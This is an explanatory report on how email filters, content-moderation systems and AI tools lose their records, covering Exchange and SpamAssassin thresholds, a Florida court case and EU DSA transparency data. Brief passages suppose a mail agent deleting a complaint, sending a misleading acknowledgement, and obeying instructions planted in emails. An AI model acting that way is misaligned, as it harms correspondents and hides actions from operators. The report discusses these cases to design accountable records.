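# Automated email filtering, content moderation and document generation: how their records go missing and what an audit trail must contain

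## What it means for an automated system to leave no usable record

Organisations use software to filter incoming email, to remove posts from the online services they run, and to write reports, letters and summaries in their name. The software often acts without anyone first looking at the individual message, post or document. The organisation it acts for is its *operator*. Later, someone may ask why an email never arrived, why a post disappeared, or where a sentence in a report came from. When the question comes from someone entitled to ask it, such as an internal auditor, a regulator, a court or the person affected, the examination that follows is a *governance review*. What the review can establish depends mostly on what the software and the people who set it up recorded at the time.

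### A deleted message, a removed post, a generated report

Exchange Server is Microsoft's mail software for organisations that run their own mail servers. Its content filter gives each incoming message a spam confidence level, a number that is higher for likelier spam, and the administrator picks the levels at which the filter acts. According to Microsoft's *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds*, the filter silently deletes any message at or above the delete threshold, and nothing in the exchange between the two mail servers tells the sender. This is a *silent discard*: the system accepts a message and then deletes it without telling sender or recipient. Suppose, to invent an example, that a supplier emails a complaint two days before a contractual deadline. The supplier's server shows that the customer's server accepted it, and the customer's staff never saw it. Both sides are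 telling the truth, and neither can explain what happened. (A Florida law firm missed a deadline to appeal in much this way.)

A filter's *classifier* is a program that estimates how likely an item is to belong to some category. Its output is a *score*, and the *threshold* is the score that triggers an action. The open-source filter SpamAssassin simply tests each message against a list of rules and adds up the points of those that apply. A message that matches rules worth 2.1, 1.9 and 1.2 points (invented values) scores 5.2, which makes it spam at the default threshold of 5.0 but not at a threshold of 6. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls the default "quite aggressive" and better suited to a single user than to an internet provider.

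A message's score alone does not explain what happened to it. Microsoft's cloud mail service rates bulk senders from 0 to 9 by how many complaints they generate. Palisade's vendor guide, *Provider deliverability · Microsoft 365 / Exchange Online*, reports that the default threshold is 7, while two ready-made security settings, Standard and Strict, use 6 and 5. The bulk filter therefore leaves a newsletter rated 6 alone at an organisation on the default, sends it to the junk folder under Standard, and quarantines it under Strict.

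Content moderation works similarly. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a hate-speech classifier that scores each post between 0 and 1. The service automatically removes posts scoring above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer, so a small difference in score can determine whether a person reads the post. Raising the threshold reduces *false positives* (posts wrongly acted on) but increases *false negatives* (posts wrongly left alone). Someone has to decide how to balance these errors, and TSPA lists the number of available reviewers among the factors that can determine that choice.

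Such a system also repeats a mistake very quickly. In March 2021, Twitter users discovered that posting the word "Memphis" could get them suspended for up to 12 hours. According to TSPA, the exact automation behind the error is unknown. Twitter may well have identified it internally, but the suspended users could not tell which rule had triggered their suspension.

A generated report has no score or threshold. A *language model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text in response to an input, such as a transcript and an instruction to summarise it. The trade publication TechTarget describes hiring tools that interview candidates, transcribe their answers and write summaries for the recruiter. (Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio, is a similar tool that is better documented.) The recruiter still makes the final decision, but may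 base it on the summary. If the model left out the one answer that would have got the candidate hired, nobody can detect the omission without comparing the original summary with the transcript.

### Logs, decision records and audit trails

All of these systems write logs. The US standards agency NIST defines a *log* as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. Software usually writes logs to help someone keep it running. A *decision record* covers one automated action and includes what the system acted on, which rule was applied, who or what took the action, and the result. An *audit trail* consists of decision records and related events that the operator keeps in order, protects from change and makes available to a reviewer.

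The log entry for the supplier's complaint might contain a time, a message number, the word "deleted" and the score 8. That would be enough for an engineer checking whether the filter is working. A decision record would also include the sender and recipient, that day's deletion threshold, the filter version, and the person who chose deletion over quarantine.

Official definitions distinguish logs from audit trails less sharply. NIST defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. The main difference in its *audit trail* entry is that the record must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same condition to *auditability*, requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an AI system decided and did. TechTarget, however, uses "audit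 trail" for little more than a good log, and reserves "decision trail" for a record that also covers the evidence, the AI's output, what the human reviewer saw and who owned the decision.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that not every automated action needs a decision record. An event log is enough if looking at the item, or mechanically applying an agreed rule, settles the matter. A filter that deletes a file identical to a known virus probably needs only an event log. The supplier's complaint is harder to classify because the comparison of 8 with the threshold was mechanical, but the supplier would dispute the choice of threshold. Brandes argues that a similar case, in which a fixed rule flags changes to clinical-trial registrations, does need a decision record, partly because the people affected may contest the choice of rule.

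### Who reviews, and what they ask

Someone reviewing a single action usually wants to know some of the following: what happened, under which rule, who was responsible, whether the action was right, and how to challenge it. A mail administrator looking for a lost message may need to know only what happened to it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sorts these needs by role, giving developers detailed traces and errors, and auditors the versions of the policy and the model, the permissions in force and any overrides. A person affected by the action gets only the part that concerns them, with the claimed basis for the action, the responsible provider and the remedy.

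*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named individual with defined authority, not a committee or a job title, whom others can ask afterwards why the decision was taken. The paper is mainly about the release of powerful AI models, but it extends the rule to the standing instructions that AI systems carry out. A delete threshold is one such instruction. The paper also warns that a record alone provides answerability, meaning that someone can explain the decision, but not accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence.

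People most want to know whether an action was right, and a record can help them find out even when it was wrong. Brandes constructed an example in which the rule was to flag changes made to a trial after enrolment had begun. The system wrongly flagged a change made before enrolment began, and its record truthfully listed both dates. Anyone who applies the rule to those dates can find the mistake, which a record of the outcome alone would have hidden.

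### Four ways a record can be missing

When a reviewer asks for a record and gets nothing useful, one of four things has usually happened:

- Nobody ever wrote it: an administrator lowers the delete threshold one Friday and notes neither the change nor the reason (an invented case).
- Someone wrote it and the system deleted it: Microsoft's cloud service holds quarantined mail for at most 30 days, after which nobody can recover the message.
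- The operator kept it, but nobody can find it or link it to the case: an AI system's log entry for an email lacks the identifier that would match the email to its approval.
- The reviewer finds it, and it lacks the answer: a removal notice names the rule and gives no hint of what in the post broke it.

The example of the missing identifier comes from a constructed case in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). A firm uses an *agent* to send documents to outsiders. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a mailbox or database. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each write a separate log.

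For one email, the agent's log lists no approval, and the approval server's records, which are complete for the relevant period, contain none that covers it. That email broke the policy. For a second email, the agent's log lists no approval and also lacks the identifier, and the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao's verdict on this email is "undecidable". The missing approval proves a violation only in the first case, because only there does the reviewer know that the server's log was complete.

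This makes the unwritten record the hardest of the four to deal with. A deleted record may leave a gap in a sequence, and an unlinked one may turn up in a search. But if an event was never recorded, no field in the log where it belongs can reveal it, as Zhao points out. The reviewer needs a second record of the same events, preferably from a writer that the first writer does not control.

Uninformative records may well be the most common kind of unusable record, at least in content moderation. EU law requires hosting services to give a *statement of reasons*, a notice explaining the decision, when they restrict content or an account, and online platforms also file these statements in a public database. Brandes sampled one statement from each of 25 platforms. The database has a field for explaining why the item fell under the rule, but in 18 of the statements no free text gave that explanation,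 and on a stricter reading the number was 24. One platform had filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements, though Brandes checked its grading.

### Reviewability

Most of these gaps arise long before anyone asks for a record. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) proposed a way to plan for them, which they call *reviewability*. They took the idea from English administrative law, where a court reviewing a public body's decision generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether the court would have made the same decision. Because a process starts well before the decision and continues after it, they divide automated decision-making into four stages and ask what someone should record at each one. The last column below applies their stages to the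 invented supplier's complaint.

| Stage | Steps it contains | What a reviewer of the deleted complaint would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Who chose a filter that can delete, and whether anyone considered the loss of legitimate mail |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which messages served as examples of spam, and how often the filter misjudged business mail in tests |
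| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The score, the threshold and filter version in force, and what happened to the message |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier complaints about lost mail, and what the operator changed in response |

Keeping only the third row is not enough. A perfect record of the decision stage would show that the complaint scored 8 against a threshold of 8, so the filter worked as configured. Any fault lies in the choice to delete instead of quarantine, or in training examples that contained few angry letters from suppliers. Cobbe and colleagues observe that problems often originate outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in mistaken assumptions about its use. They add that incomplete records can mislead reviewers into focusing on the part that happens to have records. An operator that bought its filter from a supplier may also not hold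 the records of earlier stages. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party that claimed it as intellectual property.

Recording everything is the opposite mistake, since it takes enormous storage, exposes the people in the records, and can bury the relevant entry among millions of others. Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant to the likely reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They also insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. They blame part of the problem on "unwitting opacity", where the people who build and run a system don't think to record its organisational side. This seems a more plausible cause of many missing records than concealment, though the two look alike from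 outside.

Reviewability is a method for deciding what to record, but it does not specify what a single record should look like. Brandes tries to specify this with a list of ten questions.

### Nobody to ask

Organisations managed for a long time without good records, partly because a reviewer could question the person who made a decision. If a clerk threw away a supplier's letter, an auditor could ask the clerk why, question the weak points in the explanation, and compare it with what colleagues remembered.

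A clerk's later answers can be unreliable because people forget and make excuses, though the clerk did at least see the letter. US courts, as Brandes recounts, judge a government agency on the reasons it gave when it acted and are suspicious of reasons it offers later.

Nobody saw the email, and the administrator who set the threshold can explain the setting but knows nothing about the supplier's complaint. To rerun the classification, an engineer would need the message and the same version of the classifier. The filter deleted the message, and the operator or its vendor may have retrained the classifier since. TSPA notes that moderation models need to be retrained regularly because spam and hate speech keep changing.

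When asked why it left something out of a summary, a language model will produce a fluent reason, but that reason may have little to do with what happened. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale does not identify the source of the decision.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether such reasons are connected to the decision. Small open models had to choose between several candidate answers, each with a short profile, and name something missing from the profile of one they rejected. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the item named as missing. Where the item was absent, Rastogi added it and repeated the question. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, which suggests the stated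 reasons had some connection to the decision. The effect did not hold up in a second group.

Training can make models' reports about their own decisions more accurate. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model partway through training made good decisions (a correlation of 0.82 with the right answers), but its reports on how it decided matched those decisions poorly (0.25). A different checkpoint reported faithfully. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained to explain themselves could keep describing their own behaviour as it changed, even though the training explanations stayed the same. These results are encouraging, and future models may describe their own behaviour much more accurately.

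A reviewer may ask in October about one summary that a model wrote in March. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model given the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and different explanations of those outputs. Asking the model again starts a new run, so unless someone kept the original input and output, the reviewer has nothing to compare the new answer with.

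## How an email filter disposes of a message and what it leaves behind

At least two servers handle an email, one for the sender and one for the recipient, and each can keep its own log. This makes a lost email easier to trace than most automated decisions, at least until the recipient's server accepts it. After that, what happens to the message, and whether anyone can later find out, depends on settings that only the recipient's organisation controls.

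### From connection to mailbox

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, set out the rules in *RFC 5321* (2008). In one sample session, Smith at bar.com writes to Jones, Green and Brown at foo.com. Smith's server connects, identifies itself, and gives the sender's address and then the recipients' addresses one at a time. The server at foo.com answers each with a numeric code, accepting Jones and Brown with 250 and refusing Green, who has no mailbox there, with 550. Smith's server then sends the message text, and the server at foo.com answers with another 250.

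That last 250 reply makes foo.com's server, instead of Smith's, responsible for delivering the message or reporting the failure. It must not lose the message for "frivolous reasons" such as a later crash. If delivery fails, it must normally mail a failure notice to the sender's address.

A filter can act before or after the server accepts a message. Before accepting it, the server can refuse it for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the site's operators, and the IETF recommends code 550 for refusals on policy grounds. But the server must answer quickly once the text has arrived, because a sending server that gives up waiting may send the same message twice. Slow analysis therefore has to wait until after acceptance.

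If the filter then decides the message is spam, sending a failure notice is often a bad idea, because spammers can easily forge the sender's address and the notice may reach a stranger. The IETF advises against sending notices about hostile content unless the site is confident that they will be usefully delivered. The remaining options are to put the message in the junk folder, delete it, or hold it in *quarantine*, a store outside the mailbox where an administrator (and sometimes the recipient) can inspect and release it.

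An email filter can move a message after it reaches the inbox, even if someone has already seen it. Microsoft's cloud mail service does this with a function called zero-hour auto purge, which is on by default.

### The standard's view of silent discard

The IETF says that mail servers should deliver the messages they can and return the ones they can't. It acknowledges that the volume of spam may make this impractical and that "dropping mail without notification of the sender is permitted in practice", but calls the practice "extremely dangerous". It says servers should consider doing this only when there is very high confidence that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate.

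The passage gives no numerical threshold for "very high confidence" and does not recommend recording what the server drops. An administrator who sets the delete threshold low enough to delete a supplier's complaint is arguably ignoring the advice, but the supplier cannot show this.

The IETF has approved a successor to the 2008 text. The July 2025 draft, Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2025), keeps the warning almost word for word and also lets a server drop messages that "pose a significant risk". Its revised passage on responsibility treats deliberate discard as an ordinary outcome for an accepted message. A server must now preserve the message until the next system has taken responsibility for it or "the message has been deliberately discarded".

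A sender can use an SMTP extension to ask the receiving system to confirm delivery. But Klensin and Murchison (2026) note in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* that support for such requests is not widespread, and that senders should be prepared for other systems not to recognise them.

### Who can see what afterwards

The table compares five ways in which a filter can keep a message out of the inbox.

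| Outcome | Sender | Recipient | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal during the connection | An error code, which the sending server should turn into a failure report | Nothing | At most a log entry; the server may never have received the text |
| Junk folder | Acceptance only | The message, for anyone who looks there | A log entry, and the message while it stays in the mailbox |
| Quarantine | Acceptance only, unless the administrator sends a rejection | A notification on some systems, nothing on others | The message and a log entry |
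| Silent discard | Acceptance only | Nothing | At most a log entry |
| Deletion from quarantine after a set time | Acceptance only | Nothing, apart from any earlier notification | A log entry until that expires too |

The sender reliably learns that a message was not delivered only if the filter refuses it. To the sender, the other four outcomes look the same as successful delivery. A supplier whose complaint bounces will phone instead, so refusal may be less harsh on a legitimate message than it seems.

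A human reviewer can also silently discard a quarantined message. According to Google's *Set up email quarantine*, the administrator chooses what happens when a reviewer denies delivery. One option sends the sender a rejection, and the other, "Drop message", deletes the message without telling the sender. Google never notifies recipients that it has quarantined a message, so an employee waiting for one has to think to ask about it.

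### The Florida case

In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), a Florida appeals court considered an email that disappeared after it was accepted. On 18 March 2014, a trial court had ordered the utility authority to pay attorneys' fees in a case about taking private land for public use. Press reports put the fees at up to $1 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure to file timely appeal*.

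The court clerk's system emailed the order at 7:28 p.m. on 20 March to the primary and secondary addresses of the authority's lawyers, the firm Odom & Barlow. The authority said its lawyers did not receive the order until the time to appeal had run out. When the fees went unpaid, a paralegal on the other side contacted the firm, which asked for copies. On 12 May the authority asked the trial court to cancel and reissue the order, which would have allowed a timely appeal.

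The clerk's log showed that the firm's server had accepted the messages, and the log contained no error. The clerk's IT director could not say what had happened next. Another witness, an email system designer, compared acceptance to putting a letter in a mailbox and said the message was under the recipient's control from then on.

The firm could offer almost nothing in reply. It had installed a Microsoft Exchange server in 2011, and about two months later someone configured the built-in filter to delete suspected spam permanently without alerting the recipient. William Hankins, the firm's IT consultant, advised against this because the filter was very unreliable and could catch legitimate mail. He recommended an outside filtering service, but Richard Barlow turned it down because of the cost. The server could also log email but was configured not to, to save disk space, and the firm kept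 no backups.

Stephen Reyes, another IT expert, examined the server and five workstations. He found neither the emails nor any sign that someone had destroyed them. He testified that complete logs would have let him establish whether the emails had arrived. Because he lacked complete logs, he relied on the clerk's log and concluded that the server had more likely than not received the emails.

The only surviving log of the delivery was therefore the sender's, which recorded nothing after acceptance. Nobody proved that the filter deleted the order. Hankins called it possible, and it is the obvious explanation, but one line in the firm's server log could have settled the matter. The firm had chosen not to keep that log, even though it would have been the firm's best evidence if the server had never finished receiving the messages.

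The appeals court upheld the refusal to reissue the order. Florida's rules allow relief for "excusable neglect", which can include a system failure. But the trial court could find that the firm had made "a conscious decision to use a defective email system" to save money, and the appeals court held that such a decision was not excusable. Odom & Barlow had also refused to join a motion asking about the delayed decision, and it had no routine for checking the court's website. The opposing lawyers had a paralegal check the site every three weeks.

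In 2015, the year after the order went missing, Hankins also recommended an online backup system costing roughly $700 to $1,200 a year, which the firm rejected. The recommendation came too late to save the appeal. Even an earlier backup might not have contained a message that the filter deleted on arrival, although Reyes thought that backups would have shown changes to the email system. Hankins eventually stopped working for the firm because it kept rejecting his advice.

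### How long the traces last

An organisation that uses a cloud mail service leaves much of the logging to the provider. Google's administrator customers cannot delete log data or change how long it remains available, according to Google's list of retention periods. This prevents the Florida problem of a server that writes no log, but a reviewer can only examine the data until the provider deletes it.

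| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a message | 90 days, in searches covering at most 10 days each | 30 days for ordinary searches; older messages only with the recipient's full address and the message ID |
| Quarantined spam | 15 days by default, adjustable from 1 to 30 | 30 days |

The figures for Microsoft's message tracing come from *New Message trace in Exchange admin center in Exchange Online*. The default quarantine period also depends on how the administrator created the policy. Microsoft lists 15 days for the built-in policy and for policies created by typed commands, but 30 days for those created in its web portal, so two administrators who both accept the default can keep the evidence for different lengths of time.

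Suppose the supplier's complaint from the earlier invented example goes into a Microsoft quarantine on 1 March, and the quarantine is set to keep messages for 15 days. The service deletes the complaint on 16 March. Until about 30 May, an administrator can still trace the message to learn that the filter quarantined it, but can no longer read it to judge whether the filter was right. If the supplier's lawyer writes in June, neither the message nor the trace is available.

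For older searches, Google requires the message ID, which *Find messages with Email Log Search* describes as a unique code in the message's header. Someone who never received the message doesn't have its header, so the operator may need to ask the sender for the code before searching its own logs. The search doesn't show the message's contents, but it does report whether the message went to spam and whether it was deleted after delivery.

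Even a trace that still exists can hide the filter's decision. According to Microsoft's notice about its new tracing tool, the tool shows a quarantined message's latest status, while the old tool showed the original one. If an administrator releases a message after nine days in quarantine, its status becomes "delivered". A reviewer who checks only the status would conclude that the filter never quarantined the message, although the deadline it concerned may have passed by then.

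Operators can keep logs and messages longer than the default periods. Google lets them export Gmail logs to BigQuery, its data-analysis service, and keep them there for as long as they need. Its archiving product, Vault, can hold quarantined messages beyond the 30 days. In December 2026, Microsoft plans to let organisations choose among several retention periods for message traces, according to its roadmap entry *Exchange* (2025). These options help only if the operator sets them up before it knows which message will matter.

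### Errors that nobody can count

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day and its filter wrongly catches 0.1% of them. It loses 10 messages a day, or about 3,650 a year. If the filter discards them silently and writes no log, the operator cannot count them.

A log of deletions doesn't show which ones were mistakes. If a filter deletes 20,000 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones a day, the log will show 20,010 deletions, the same total the operator would get by counting messages in and out. Someone has to look at the messages to find the mistakes, and the main advantage of quarantine is that it keeps the messages for review. Every message that a user or administrator releases as legitimate is an error the operator can count. Random checks find errors slowly, because only one in 2,001 quarantined messages in this example is legitimate. Someone who checked 200 a day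 would find one about every ten days.

Complaints are a poor substitute. If one lost message in twenty leads to a phone call, the operator hears about one every two days and might put its error rate at 0.005%, a twentieth of the true figure. But its staff see every piece of spam that gets through and complain about it. An administrator who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly reasons to make the filter stricter and, if the filter discards messages silently, won't see the additional legitimate messages lost as a result.

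### Testing a filter from outside

People who can't see a provider's records can still send messages to accounts they control and check where the messages end up. In a 2025 dispute over political fundraising, the consulting firm Targeted Victory, whose clients include Republican campaign organisations, sent emails through Gmail that were identical except for the donation link. One linked to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, and the other to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Gmail flagged the WinRed version as spam and let the other through, according to the news report *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens "American freedoms"*.

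On 28 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Google's chief executive to warn that Gmail's filtering might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. His letter cited press coverage of the test (Ferguson, 2025). Google replied that its filters use "a variety of objective signals", including how users mark their emails (Storyboard18, *Google's Gmail faces federal scrutiny over allegations of political bias*).

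Experts who track spam volumes worldwide gave the security news site Krebs on Security another explanation for the result. In *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025), they say WinRed's messages get blocked more often because its methods of sending bulk email have become much spammier than ActBlue's.

The test is sensibly designed. If the result holds up over repeated pairs of emails, the link must be causing the difference, because nothing else differs. But either a filter with a partisan rule or a neutral filter that had learned from users' spam reports to treat WinRed links as a sign of spam would produce this result. The second explanation seems more plausible, given what the spam trackers observed and who paid Targeted Victory. To determine which is correct, an investigator would need to know when Gmail began treating the link as a sign of spam and which signals caused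 it to do so. Google holds that information.

Google's support team acknowledged how it had classified links to WinRed only after weeks of back and forth, according to a New York Post passage that Ferguson quotes. The Republican National Committee sued Google over similar claims in 2022, and a federal court dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The committee has since revived it, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

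Outside tests work best for detecting a consistent rule, such as one that penalises a particular link. Scattered errors are much harder to catch. At the 0.1% error rate in the invented example, a sender would need about 3,000 independent test messages for a 95% chance of losing at least one, since the chance with *n* messages is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Suddenly sending that many messages may also make the sender look like a spammer.

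Senders once had more information about filtering decisions. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace how spam filtering changed from shared blocklists to large providers' classifiers. Volunteers ran the early blocklists using fairly open criteria, and a listed sender could ask for removal. The lists could be crude, and some blocked entire ranges of addresses. The classifiers learn from the mail of many customers and catch more spam, but senders get no explanation of why a message did or didn't arrive. Gamba and colleagues conclude that inboxes improved while the organised ability to challenge filtering collapsed, but they leave open whether the improvement required that loss.

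### When an agent handles the mail

A spam filter chooses among a few fixed actions, but an agent with access to a mailbox can sort messages, write replies, forward attachments and delete whole conversations, usually following an instruction in ordinary language. It does most of this after delivery, when the receiving server has already done what SMTP requires, so SMTP does not require a failure notice if the agent deletes a message.

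This makes the server's log less useful to the operator. In another invented example, an office manager tells an agent to archive newsletters, answer routine questions and delete junk. A supplier complains by replying to an old newsletter, and the agent deletes the reply. The server's log correctly shows that the complaint reached the manager's mailbox. In a dispute like the Florida one, the operator's own log would now support the supplier, and only a record of the agent's action could show why nobody read the message.

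A reviewer has no score or threshold to look up, so the record needs to contain the manager's instruction, the text the agent received, the model version and the action the agent took.

An automatic reply can hide an unhandled complaint for longer than silent discard would. If the agent answers "Thank you, we are looking into this" and archives the complaint, the supplier has written confirmation that someone is dealing with it and will probably stop chasing, whereas silence would eventually have led to a phone call. The operator has also made a statement that none of its staff know about, and the supplier may be the only person who has read both messages.

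An agent can also mistake text in an email for an instruction, for example to forward an invoice or delete earlier messages in the conversation. A spammer who fools a filter can do little more than get that one message misplaced. An agent's record needs to keep the user's instructions separate from text that arrived by email, so that a reviewer can tell which of them led to a deletion.

Google keeps log events for six months for both Gemini, the AI assistant in its office software, and Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated workflows. Ordinary searches of the email log go back only 30 days. A reviewer who checks in the third month may therefore find the agent's log entry but need the message ID to trace the email it concerned.

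An operator can avoid some of this trouble by limiting the agent's permissions. If the agent can move messages to a holding folder but can't delete them, its mistakes stay where someone can find and count them, as they do in quarantine. Replies need a different safeguard, because nobody can take back a message once the recipient has it. The operator can have the agent save replies as drafts for a person to send, at least where a reply could commit the operator to something.

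## What automated content moderation records, and what its public records leave out

Content moderation leaves far more public records than email filtering does. In the European Union, online platforms file statements of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public database, and the largest platforms also publish totals twice a year. Researchers can therefore compare two records of the same decisions, and on several platforms the totals differ by millions.

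### From detection to appeal

Suppose a small museum posts a photograph of a 1930s propaganda poster, with a caption explaining how the poster misled people. As in the earlier hate-speech example, the platform removes posts that score above 0.99 and sends those scoring from 0.8 to 0.99 to a human moderator.

The platform may detect the post when a classifier scores it on arrival, a program matches the image against a list of known forbidden files, or a user reports it. EU law gives priority to reports from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that national regulators recognise for their expertise in illegal content. The platform needs to record what started the case. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a mistake won't know whether to examine the classifier, the list or the report.

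If the classifier scores the poster at 0.995, the platform removes it without anyone looking at it. The score, the threshold and the classifier version are enough to explain the removal. At 0.85, the post goes into a queue for a moderator, who will probably remove it if the screen shows the image without the caption. The record will then show that a person confirmed the violation. Unless the platform also stored what the moderator saw, nobody can later work out why the moderator repeated the classifier's mistake.

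The museum then gets a notice and can appeal. If a second moderator restores the post, the platform has found a false positive.

| Step | What the platform can store | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | What raised the alert, and when | Posts that no program or user picked up |
| Scoring | The score and the classifier version | Scores too low to trigger anything |
| Automatic action or queue | The action, the threshold, the moderator's decision | What the moderator saw |
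| Notice | The rule and the date | What in the post broke the rule |
| Appeal | The outcome | Mistakes that nobody appealed |

The largest gap in the public records is posts that stay up. A hateful post that scores 0.79 triggers no action or notice, so it isn't in any list of decisions. The platform can only estimate how many such posts it has missed, for instance by having people check a random sample.

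A platform can also leave a post up and show it to fewer people. The museum would see its post in the usual place and might notice only that 200 people had viewed it instead of the usual 5,000. EU law requires the platform to explain this restriction if it imposed it because the post was illegal or broke its rules. But recommendation systems also push posts down because they predict that few people will want to see them, and the platform doesn't have to explain that. The museum can't tell which of the two happened. If the platform treats the change as ordinary ranking, the museum has no decision to appeal.

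### What EU law makes platforms publish

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires hosting services to provide a statement of reasons when they restrict content for being illegal or breaking their terms. The statement must disclose any use of automation, and it is required whether someone complained or the service found the content itself.

Online platforms must then file their statements "without undue delay" in the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs. The public entry includes the type of content, the category of violation, dates, and whether software detected the item or decided what to do with it. It doesn't include the post or identify the user. A researcher could learn that a platform removed an image for hate speech on a particular day, but not that the image was a museum exhibit.

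On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The database classed 43% of the decisions, roughly 1.6 billion, as fully automated. The most common category of violation was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

Platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals instead of individual decisions. They must publish them at least once a year, or twice if they are *very large online platforms*, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Each company used to choose its own format. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), their categories now match those in the database, so anyone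 can check the two against each other.

### Two records of the same decisions

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' reports for the same months.

Most moderation on these platforms is *own-initiative*, meaning the platform acts without an outside complaint or order. The table shows how many own-initiative actions against violations of the platform's terms appear in each record. The two columns should roughly agree.

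| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
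| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

YouTube's two records nearly match for advertisements. For videos, comments and other user content, it reported about 176 actions for every statement it filed. Mislabelled statements can't explain this gap, because YouTube filed only 51.88 million statements in total and nearly all concerned advertisements. Article 17 exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, which could cover a lot of comment spam, so part of the gap may be lawful, but neither record shows how much.

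The database contains 1,755,538 Snapchat actions that began with someone reporting illegal content, while the company's own report lists 2,961. For actions Snapchat took on its own initiative, the database contains fewer than the report. Snapchat may have filed some of these under the wrong heading, but counting all 1,755,538 statements as own-initiative would still leave more than 17 million actions without a statement in the database.

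The records are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their statements as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated, but claimed very high levels of full automation in its report. TikTok marked 91% as fully automated. These platforms may well work in similar ways but define "fully" differently. A company might call a decision partly automated because an engineer wrote the removal rule, or because a moderator would look at the post on appeal. The museum could not tell from "partly automated" whether anyone had looked at its poster. The inconsistent labels also make the database's 43% hard to interpret. If Facebook and Instagram still mark none of their decisions as fully automated, the true share is probably higher.

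X is the oddest case. Nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements concerned synthetic media, such as deepfakes, and according to those statements people made practically every decision by hand on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. X also filed almost nothing during the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay between making a decision and filing the statement was 30.9 days. TikTok's was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the same day. (These delays concern the public entry. The user may have heard sooner.)

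X's transparency report, by contrast, was among the best of the eight. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers gave X 4.67 for the report and 1.00 for the database. They suspect that separate teams produce the two, which seems likely. If so, X had much better information about its moderation than it put in the database.

Even user counts can be unreliable. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Comparing countries by removals per user would therefore give a badly misleading rate for the Netherlands.

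### What earlier studies found

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes earlier research that found the same mismatch at Facebook and Instagram, with both platforms reporting extensive full automation but marking no statement as fully automated. The common format made the mismatch easier to measure but evidently didn't resolve it.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms, dated March to October 2024, around the European Parliament elections in June. It found the same pattern at X, which marked 99% of its recent decisions as manual and reported no delay between a post appearing and its removal. The analysis concerned the database, so it wasn't a second test of the totals in the table.

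The researchers mainly wanted to know whether platforms had moderated differently because of the elections. The platforms had described special measures in their risk reports, including extra monitoring and dedicated teams, but the database showed no meaningful change in the number or speed of decisions around the vote. The database can't show whether the measures had little effect or worked in ways that produce no statement, such as preventing harmful posts from spreading.

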